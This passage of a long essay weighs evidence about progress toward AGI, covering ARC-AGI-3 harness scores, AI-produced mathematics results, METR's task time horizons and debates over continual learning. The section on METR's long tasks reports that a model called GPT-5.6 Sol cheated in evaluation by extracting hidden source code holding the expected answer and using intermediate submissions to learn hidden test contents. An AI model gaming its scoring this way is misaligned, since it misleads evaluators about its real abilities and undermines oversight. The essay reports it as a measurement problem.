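The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores higher in the adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness with reasoning at its maximum. The article also warns against the comparison many news stories made between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. In that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large gain for two models tested a couple of months apart.

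A harness can also raise scores because it contains some of its designers' intelligence. Researchers at Duke University built one around three of the public games. In a variant of another game, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in yet another game the score stayed at 0%. The Provider Adapter gives Astra a better memory, but no strategies for the games. The human players could remember what they had just been thinking, so the adapter's result seems the fairer comparison with humans. ARC Prize considers the Standard harness better for comparing companies' models, and thinks a future AGI should succeed even with it.

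In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the median human finisher on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved. Chollet's definition concerns how much experience a learner needs, and by that measure Astra did better than people, though it cost around 20 times as much.

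ARC Prize had expected AI models to keep needing more moves than people, even once they could finish the games. It now says that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have figured out how a game works. This matters because ARC Prize made its prediction beforehand, for reasons much like Benson-Tilsen's.

Astra's notes are also relevant to his claim that LLMs can't form new concepts when a problem requires them. For each game, Astra developed a compact notation for the objects, the rules and its plans. In one game, it recorded the lengths of several mechanisms and wrote its next steps as a sequence of extensions and retractions. It at least built a working description of something unfamiliar. But the foundation makes its games from simple ingredients such as symmetry, gravity and objects that block one another, so Astra may have been combining ideas it already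 had. Playing also didn't change Astra's weights, so the description existed only in its notes and reasoning.

ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but doesn't claim it is AGI. The benchmark's games are small, always respond to a move in the same way, and have a definite end. Real research often has none of these properties. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

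### How Chollet's assessment changed

When Chollet complained in 2024 that OpenAI had delayed AGI by five to ten years, he was assuming that LLMs were a dead end. At the end of that year, he called o3 "a genuine breakthrough, marking a qualitative shift in AI capabilities". By April 2026, the foundation had credited reasoning models with some fluid intelligence, in a paper that lists him as the benchmark's designer. But it argued that they could reason well only in fields where they had plenty of knowledge and their answers could be checked exactly. It considered machines that could adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" still "well outside our reach". Five months later, Chollet reviewed ARC Prize's article on Astra before it was published.

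Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, still attributes to him a "steadfast belief" that LLMs won't bring AGI closer. The article relies on the 2024 interview and is out of date about the results of his test. Chollet still defines intelligence in much the same way, but he now thinks considerably more highly of systems built on LLMs. His statements about o3 and the foundation's 2026 publications don't give a date for AGI, so they shouldn't be taken to imply a particular timeline. He also has some grounds for saying he was right about pretraining alone, since the models that did well on his puzzles needed something more.

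### Wyeth's question

In February 2025, Cole Wyeth wrote that LLMs had memorised more than any person could but had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". In a discussion of his essay *My model of what is going on with LLMs* (Wyeth, 2025), he argued that a person who knew that much would surely have noticed something new, so LLMs must lack some kind of thinking.

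Demski replied with a second-hand story about a chemist who couldn't get one step of a synthesis to work. An LLM suggested a cause and a change to the setup that fixed the problem. The suggestion seemed so ordinary that the chemist assumed it was already on the internet, but he couldn't find it even when he knew what to look for. Another commenter objected that Wyeth's test would also exclude most people, since they have never made a discovery either. The commenter also asked what Wyeth would think if a model became the main contributor to a paper in pure mathematics or theoretical physics. Wyeth answered that this "would completely change my mind" if the result was true and at least somewhat interesting.

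Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in February 2026, models solved over half of the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge, with varying degrees of human help. Mathematicians had kept the solutions off the internet. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Daniel Litt, who had listed the obstacles to AI doing research on its own, described it as the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes another mathematician praising its "original ingenious ideas".

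Wyeth's question, read literally, has been answered. The answer has some value even for people who never shared his view, because he named the test before anyone knew the result.

### From test questions to open problems

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems. When Epoch AI introduced the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4.

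The problems are difficult enough to occupy specialists, but the people who wrote them knew the answers, which a program can check. A high score shows that a model can do mathematics that is new to it, but only problems that are still open can test whether it can do anything new to mathematicians.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an early version of Astra. OpenAI said no one had made progress on the main result for any of the problems in at least a decade. Some experts soon complained, Scientific American reported, that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. If they are right, those two results still count as mathematics, but they are weaker evidence that the model came up with an original idea.

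It was also unclear how often the model had failed. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions took roughly $2,000 of computation, which seems to mean all ten together. Willison (2026) took it as $2,000 for each, and noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. In *OpenAI, updated* (2026), on his blog Persiflage, the number theorist Frank Calegari later passed on a rumour that the company had tried something like 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of about 2%. He didn't know how reliable the source was, but thought the figure of 500 plausible.

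### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI was more open about failures on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts fall into 372 groups, each about one problem or result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the groups and solutions to special cases for another 27%. That would be about 234 full solutions, or about 6% of the problems the model was given.

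OpenAI followed one simple procedure for most of the problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company prompted the model to resolve the problem and present a full solution even if the problem was "open". A successful attempt used about three hours of computation on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much, OpenAI spent between about $1,100 and $11,000 for each of the 372 results. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples and the rest were general proofs, so the model wasn't mostly searching for single cases that break a rule.

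OpenAI supplied complete proofs in Lean for 42% of the results. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The check very reliably shows whether the conclusion follows, but someone still has to confirm that the conclusion written in Lean is the theorem mathematicians cared about. Nobody had done this for the collection when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release. They were less worried about the most famous result, on the Riemann zeta function, because its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard definition. Someone outside OpenAI had also rerun the computer check of that proof.

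The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them. It revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for research mathematics. A group of mathematicians OpenAI had consulted about the release didn't endorse the findings, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

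The mathematical physicist Peter Woit was much harsher. In *Slopocalypse*, he called the collection a disorganised mess and asked whether anyone should trust the Lean checks. He also accused OpenAI of grabbing solved problems because mathematicians give credit for them, even though the field's real aim is understanding. Some of the manuscripts apparently do little to provide it. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы* retells how a mathematician found a paper on a problem that had long interested him and thought the text so incomprehensible that he would have rejected it as a referee.

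A proof can be unreadable and disorganised but still correct and original. The 58% without a formal proof deserve more caution, at least until specialists have worked through them. But even if a large share of those fail, well over 100 results would remain, provided the formal statements match the problems. That is enough to show that LLMs don't only repeat mathematics they have read.

### One result, examined for a new idea

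The zeta function's zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) control how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros all lie in a vertical strip of the plane where the first coordinate, called the real part, is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all of these zeros lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is 1/2. Before October 2026, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver at the edges of the strip that got thinner further up.

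OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. The number of primes below *x* can therefore differ from the predicted number by at most about *x*^(7/8). For the roughly 2 × 10^22 primes below 10^24, the new bound limits the error to around 10^21, ignoring constants and other small factors, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to around 10^12.

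The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said a person who proved this would get an instant Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Calegari said nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the full hypothesis. Yet Leech and colleagues aren't sure the proof needed much originality. The 199-page paper contains a new sieve, a technique for estimating how many numbers remain after removing those with certain factors. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

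That description suggests recombination more than a new concept. OpenAI also departed from its usual procedure for this result, so the model probably used far more than three hours of computation, and people edited the text. A long search among known methods therefore seems the better explanation. But generations of experts hadn't managed to complete that search, and making two methods compatible can itself take a new idea, so there is no sharp line between adapting old concepts and building a new one.

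The result strongly supports one of Demski's arguments, that combining what people already know could take a system far beyond any human expert. It gives less support to the claim that LLMs have what Benson-Tilsen calls generators of understanding. He asked for concepts that mathematicians would take from LLMs and build theories on. Four other manuscripts in OpenAI's collection cite the zeta paper, and Leech and colleagues point to a follow-up elsewhere. The new sieve will start to look like such a concept if mathematicians go on to use it for other problems, but not if they cite only the theorem.

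In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge made a larger claim when he announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), Calegari welcomed the news and looked forward to mathematicians understanding the proof. He thought Alpöge's success with AI came from both skill in directing the systems and access to better ones, but couldn't say how much each had contributed. Even if the proof is correct, it may be hard to tell how many of its ideas came from the model.

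### Training, checking and repeated attempts

Sceptics have several explanations for these successes that don't credit LLMs with general intelligence. One is that developers trained the models specifically for these tests. Evidence from the first two versions of ARC-AGI makes this a serious possibility for the third, since a developer could generate thousands of similar games. Targeted training is harder when the private games differ from the public ones, but few of the private games might be unfamiliar to a model trained on enough varied games.

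Training on similar problems can't so easily explain a proof of an open theorem. In mathematics, the objection is instead that the crucial ideas may already have been in the data, as the experts complained about the August results. A more serious dispute concerns OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. 24tv.ua reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, accused the company of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied it. If the accusation were true, that proof would be poor evidence of the model's originality, but one disputed case can't explain hundreds of results across most areas of mathematics.

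The reply about checkable fields has held up better. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says reasoning models can automate work in any field where they have enough knowledge and an exact check on their answers. Mathematics meets both conditions unusually well. A game in ARC-AGI-3 requires little knowledge, but the player can see when a level is complete. The foundation's account therefore predicts success in both areas, although the foundation didn't expect models to learn the games so soon or so efficiently. The tests provide little evidence about whether models can choose a good research question, or do work in which nobody can tell for years whether an idea was useful.

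Sceptics can also point to the number of attempts. Trying 4,000 problems lets a model find the ones that happen to suit it, though it won't make a wrong 60-page argument valid by chance. If one in ten needed only known ideas in a combination nobody had tried, a system that could only recombine known ideas might have solved up to 400. OpenAI claims at least partial success on 372, so the total, though impressive, fits Benson-Tilsen's view about as well as Demski's.

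A change in the success rate would be more informative. The rate seems to have risen from around 2% in August to 9% in October, counting partial solutions, but the first figure is a rumour and the problems were different. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, which shows how much the rate depends on who chooses the problems. Giving each new model the same list of problems and the same budget would avoid this. If models can only recombine, progress should slow once they have solved the problems suited to recombination, even as they get more computation.

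### What would count against each side

The next version of ARC-AGI will be a good test for both sides if ARC Prize keeps its design secret until launch and gives models adequate memory. A score near the human level at launch would be hard to explain by targeted training. If the leading models instead start near zero again and catch up only after their developers have had time to prepare, this would suggest that each success has been narrower than it looked. The 0.5% score at the launch of the third version seemed to show this, but since OpenAI's finding about discarded reasoning, it is unclear how much of the failure was due to the models.

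Benson-Tilsen asked for evidence that mathematicians regularly build on concepts from LLMs, and in mathematics that would still be the best evidence against his view. This will take time to observe, because people have to understand a proof before they can borrow from it. The evidence would be stronger if the concepts proved useful in a field where no program can check the answers.

Demski's view would be less plausible if mathematicians studied the October proofs closely and found only known techniques, while later models kept failing on the remaining problems. The strongest evidence against it would be a problem that several generations of models failed to solve despite large budgets, and that a person then solved by introducing one new idea.

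## The length of tasks that models can complete

Models now solve nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. Once models get close to full marks on a test, it can no longer measure how much the next model has improved, and nobody can directly compare its scores with those on the harder test that replaces it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR got around this problem in 2025 by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale, the time each takes a skilled person.

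### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks. The 66 shortest, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take a person one to 30 seconds. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. The remaining seven are machine learning problems that people had eight hours to work on.

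Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and METR recorded 2,529 hours of their work. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which very slow attempts affect less than they would an ordinary average. Researchers estimated the length of tasks that nobody had completed under test conditions.

Each model then tried each task about eight times, using software that let it run commands, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve:

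p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The bracket is zero when t equals h, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls this the 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of tasks the model can do by how long they take people, and the model usually works several times faster than a person.

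In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises the care METR took over the tasks but thinks that how long a task takes people is the wrong measure of its difficulty. The data partly support this measure, because the logarithm of that time explains about four-fifths of the variation in how often models succeed at a task. But two tasks that take people equally long can still differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

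### From two seconds to a working week

METR has added longer tasks twice, in January and November 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists several of METR's results, and *METR Benchmarking* (Metavert) has others from early 2026. The latest result is in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of it.

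| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | Lee |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes | Lee |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours | Lee |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 5.9 hours | Metavert |
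| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5 to 66) | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | Metavert |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | Faisal |

From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240). It has grown faster since. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days when it released its revised tasks as Time Horizon 1.1. Other estimates are slightly slower. *METR Time Horizons* describes growth of about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same figure Faisal gives for the November update.

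At the old rate, horizons would have grown from o3's 110 minutes to about ten hours by the time OpenAI released Astra, and Astra's horizon is about four times that. Changes to the tasks could explain a little of the difference, since GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set and about three hours on the revised one.

### Turning the trend into dates

To turn a horizon into a date, a forecaster counts the doublings between the current horizon and a longer one, then multiplies by the doubling time. A work-month is about 167 hours and a work-year about 2,000. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the results are:

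| Target | Doublings needed | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 3.4 | 14 months (May 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |
| Work-year | 7 | 28 months (July 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |

If task length starts at Astra's 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a work-month in April 2027 and a work-year in May 2028. The newer measurement therefore hardly changes the dates projected from the faster trend. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that models would reach a work-month around the middle of 2029.

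An error in the starting point matters much less than an error in the rate. If the true horizon in March was only eight hours, every date comes one doubling, or four months, later. If the horizon doubles every eight months instead of every four, the wait for models that can complete work-year tasks grows from 28 months to 56.

Even if a system in 2028 could complete tasks that take a person a year of work, it might still be far from AGI, because METR's tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended the method to other activities, including self-driving and operating a computer. On *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new measurements, METR says the other trends are also exponential but the horizons themselves differ. METR expects horizons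 to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

The times also come from people who are new to the project, and someone who knows it can be far quicker. Kwa and colleagues had both contractors and maintainers work on some real issues from METR's own code. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. Contractors generally took five to 18 times as long, and models' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio held for long tasks, a maintainer could do a contractor's month of work in 9 to 33 hours. The ratio probably shrinks on longer tasks, because a contractor has to learn the code only once, but a one-month horizon still doesn't mean that a model can replace an experienced employee for a month.

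The trend also doesn't reach AGI at any particular task length. A system that could do everything experts do would have an infinite horizon, and a quantity that keeps doubling never becomes infinite. Kwa and colleagues chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long. A month is therefore a sensible milestone for automating software work, but anyone who uses it to date AGI has to argue separately that the rest of intellectual work will follow.

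### How much reliability matters

Few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, though both doubled at almost the same rate. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% but 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025) on the forum LessWrong. If the two horizons keep growing at the same rate, a fivefold gap means that models will reach any given task length at 80% about 2.3 doublings later than at 50%, or about nine months at the current pace.

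Some work needs much higher reliability. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects 99% horizons to follow a similar trend. Extending GPT-5's fitted curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 30 seconds, roughly 280 times shorter than its 50% horizon. The extrapolation is crude, but if horizons double every four months, closing a gap that size would take more than two and a half years.

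Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation in 2025 for why success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

p = 2^(−t/h)

If Ord's model is right, an AI with a 16-hour horizon would complete a 32-hour task a quarter of the time. Its 80% horizon would be about five hours and its 99% horizon about 14 minutes. To reach a horizon of one work-year, it would have to make fatal mistakes 125 times less often, but it would not need a new kind of ability.

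The simplest version doesn't fit METR's results very well. It predicts an 80% horizon about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it was four to six times shorter. It also doesn't easily explain GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of these tasks and always failed at another third. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts at a task (the number METR now makes) would all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time.

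Ord's idea could still be right if the rate of fatal mistakes varies a lot between tasks. But then something other than length determines which tasks a model can do, and working more carefully may not help with the tasks it always fails. The model could fail those because it lacks a concept, as Benson-Tilsen would suspect, or because of something as ordinary as trouble with a particular tool.

### Few long tasks, and a model that cheated

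METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could show the limit of its ability. METR first reported a horizon of about 14.5 hours, then corrected it to 12, with an interval from five hours to 66. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." By May, METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

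METR usually replies that the trend is more certain than any single point, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together. This argument is weaker at the top of the scale, where the newest models' results depend on a few tasks that have no effect on the older models' results. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. The November update makes it less likely that the acceleration was a statistical accident, since the fast pace continued on a set with much longer tasks. However, METR estimated how long people would take on those tasks, so a systematic error could still distort the trend.

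In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin also objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample. METR's own data show how much the results depend on the people tested. Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon for their human testers in the same way as for the models and got about 1.5 hours, although METR paid the testers for up to eight hours on a task. The researchers think this figure is too low, because the payments encouraged people to give up early and move on. Even so, a 16-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do twice what a person can do in a working day.

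METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June. When METR (2026) evaluated the model before release, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. Sol's horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts these attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. The difference is 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress.

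The attempts in which Sol cheated don't show whether it could have done the assigned work. They don't show that it was weak either, since finding a hidden answer can take considerable skill. As models get better at exploiting the software that scores them, automatic scoring will become a less reliable measure even of programming ability.

### Clean tests and untidy work

Most of Witkin's criticism is that the tasks are unrealistic, which METR had already pointed out itself. A program scores every task in the original set. None involves working with other people or AI systems, few penalise a single mistake, and the task environment rarely changes unless the model changes it.

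Kwa and colleagues tested whether this matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as novelty, limited resources and a changing environment. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at about the same rate on the messier and less messy halves of the set, and the researchers saw no plateau on the messier half. This is decent evidence that moderate messiness lowers models' performance without stopping their improvement. It doesn't show whether the same is true of much messier work, because even the messiest tasks had answers a program could check.

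METR later found that models perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result. One of the issues from METR's own code required adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer finished it in under five minutes, but models failed all 30 attempts.

OpenAI's internal data show a similar gap. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) complete its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

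In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do. After allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, he calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI. His figure for Google is about nine minutes. METR's chart shows four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam also says the gap is growing.

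Whether the gap is growing seems to depend on the success rate. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's figures, with each group of tasks placed at its midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. It doubles about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon hardly changes, going from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough because it uses only two groups of tasks, and researchers may have given the agents harder work as they improved. But it suggests that models are getting better at hard research tasks much faster than they are becoming reliable on easy ones, which contradicts METR's expectation that horizons at different success rates will grow together.

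METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing a report in MIT Technology Review, says that models had to design new tests of AI and that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI got a similar result with its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

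The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another METR measure, the "expenditure horizon", which doesn't depend on passing or failing. It is the budget at which a person and an AI system would achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. Six models could spend up to $10,000 per attempt. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the best model, Opus 4.8, achieved a gain of about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought around 70% of the models' ideas were usable, but many weren't very original.

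### Whether the curve will bend

Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months. A 16-hour horizon then reaches a work-year after 21 months and becomes infinite after 40 months, which is July 2029 if counted from March 2026. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer, the horizon reaches a work-year after 38 months and never becomes infinite. The first three doublings take 11 months if doublings are speeding up and 13 months if they are slowing down. With intervals as wide as Opus 4.6's, forecasters can't use METR's data to distinguish the two cases until it is almost too late for the answer to be useful.

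In the data up to March 2025, METR found that a steady exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a curve rising to infinity. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* nevertheless assumed that doublings would speed up, and put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes that August, a commenter replying to tdo called it strong evidence against the curve and couldn't see how any model would reach eight times that within the year. None did, but Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours a few months later. The revised tasks make the comparison inexact, but the forecast was only a few months off, and dismissing it because of GPT-5 was premature.

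Kwa and colleagues thought the trend was more likely to speed up than slow down as developers trained models to do long tasks. They also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. METR's finding that AI has helped roughly double the pace of development at Anthropic gives this some support.

The case for slower growth rests on the limit to reinforcement learning that Ord pointed out. *METR Time Horizons* expects that limit to slow the trend in 2026 or 2027, but still says the current rate suggests AGI in about three years. By November 2026, the slowdown hadn't appeared in METR's figures.

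These arguments rest on different views of what makes a long task hard. Someone who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, because both require the same planning, checking and recovery from mistakes. If LLMs are acquiring those general skills, each doubling should be easier than the last, and the curve should bend upwards. This assumes either that models are also developing what Benson-Tilsen calls generators of understanding, or that very long projects mostly don't require them.

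Benson-Tilsen's view suggests that a model's horizon on long research projects would level off if the model couldn't find better ways of thinking about a problem. Such projects often reach a point where the existing way fails, and the model would get stuck there however carefully it followed its plan. METR's standard tasks probably wouldn't reveal this limit, because they come with clear instructions and an answer that a program can check. So Benson-Tilsen could expect the horizon on those tasks to keep doubling, and he told Wyeth as much about software tasks of 8 to 16 hours.

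If continued doubling were 90% likely on Demski's view and 75% likely on Benson-Tilsen's, observing it would favour Demski's view by a ratio of only 1.2. It would be much stronger evidence about when AI will automate programming, which both men expect to happen before AGI.

The judgement tasks could distinguish between their views better. If models lack only practice and reliability, they should start to design useful tests within a few doublings of the standard horizon, much as they went from failing hour-long programming tasks to completing week-long ones. A complete failure in 2026 doesn't rule this out, since very low scores can rise quickly. But if horizons on checkable tasks pass a month and then a year while METR's staff still find nothing in the models' work that they want to use, a lack of practice and reliability will be a poor explanation, and Benson-Tilsen's will look much better.

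## Learning on the job, and whether AGI needs a different kind of system

A new employee who designs a useless test in her first month will probably design a better one by her sixth, because colleagues tell her what was wrong and she remembers it. An LLM ordinarily doesn't improve this way, since its weights stay fixed while people use it. Researchers call it continual learning when a system keeps learning from experience while in use and retains what it learns. Some people think LLMs' lack of this ability explains why they score so well on tests but replace so few workers.

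### Why Patel kept his human editors

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who wrote the 2023 debate between a believer and a sceptic, came to expect AGI later because of his attempts to use LLMs. By June 2025, Patel (2025) had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy automatic transcripts, choose clips to post and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, even though the jobs are short and involve only text, which should suit an LLM. He kept paying people because they improved, whereas a model got no better after the first day. His editors noticed small things themselves and worked out what his audience liked.

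Users can write better instructions, but Patel thought this a poor substitute for practice. He imagined a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes notes for the next one. However good the notes were, no pupil would be able to play Charlie Parker just from reading them.

Models do pick things up within a session. If Patel rewrote the first few paragraphs of a draft, the LLM's suggestions for the next one got better, but what it had picked up was lost when the session ended. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, handles long sessions by compressing the earlier part into a summary. Patel found that it often undid an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for it.

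He estimated that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for invoices. He gave the same odds that by 2032 AI could learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. He expected enormous effects after that, because copies of one model could do different jobs and pool what they learned.

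*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) added an argument based on companies' spending. Companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments in which models learned to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use, so a company that expected to have a human-like learner soon would have little reason to buy these environments.

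He also described a dinner at which a biologist said part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that they could easily train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, the next laboratory has a different small task, and human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for each task.

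Slow adoption by employers is the usual alternative explanation for AI's modest effects. Patel rejected it, citing an argument from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn. Byrnes argued that skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately, so equally capable AI should too. Patel noted that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, about 10,000 times the AI companies' revenue by his count. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue had passed $100 billion, narrowing the gap to a few hundred times. Patel had expected revenue to reach hundreds of billions by 2030, so the models seem to be getting useful faster than he thought.

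### Whether the gap is one of degree

An *AI 2027* co-author replied to Patel that they hardly disagreed about the taxes. They differed on continual learning, which the co-author gave a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. The co-author expected AI to become better than people at programming first, and then to speed up the research that would solve the remaining problems.

In another reply, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research questioned whether human learning differs so much from reinforcement learning. In his view, people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust. Models judge their own work less reliably and gain less from each attempt, but he considered both to be differences of degree and said both were shrinking. He also thought that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that something other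 than an inability to learn on the job was holding models back on most useful tasks.

A difference of degree can be large, as Greenblatt's own figures show. He estimated that a human lifetime involves roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP of computation, and he expected training runs to reach 10^27 FLOP soon, more than 3,000 times as much. A model trained at that scale would be far more capable than any human if it learned as much from each FLOP as a talented person does. Greenblatt still expected AI to fully automate AI research before it matched the best people's sample efficiency, so he didn't conclude that AGI must wait for developers to close this gap.

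### What programmers got done with AI

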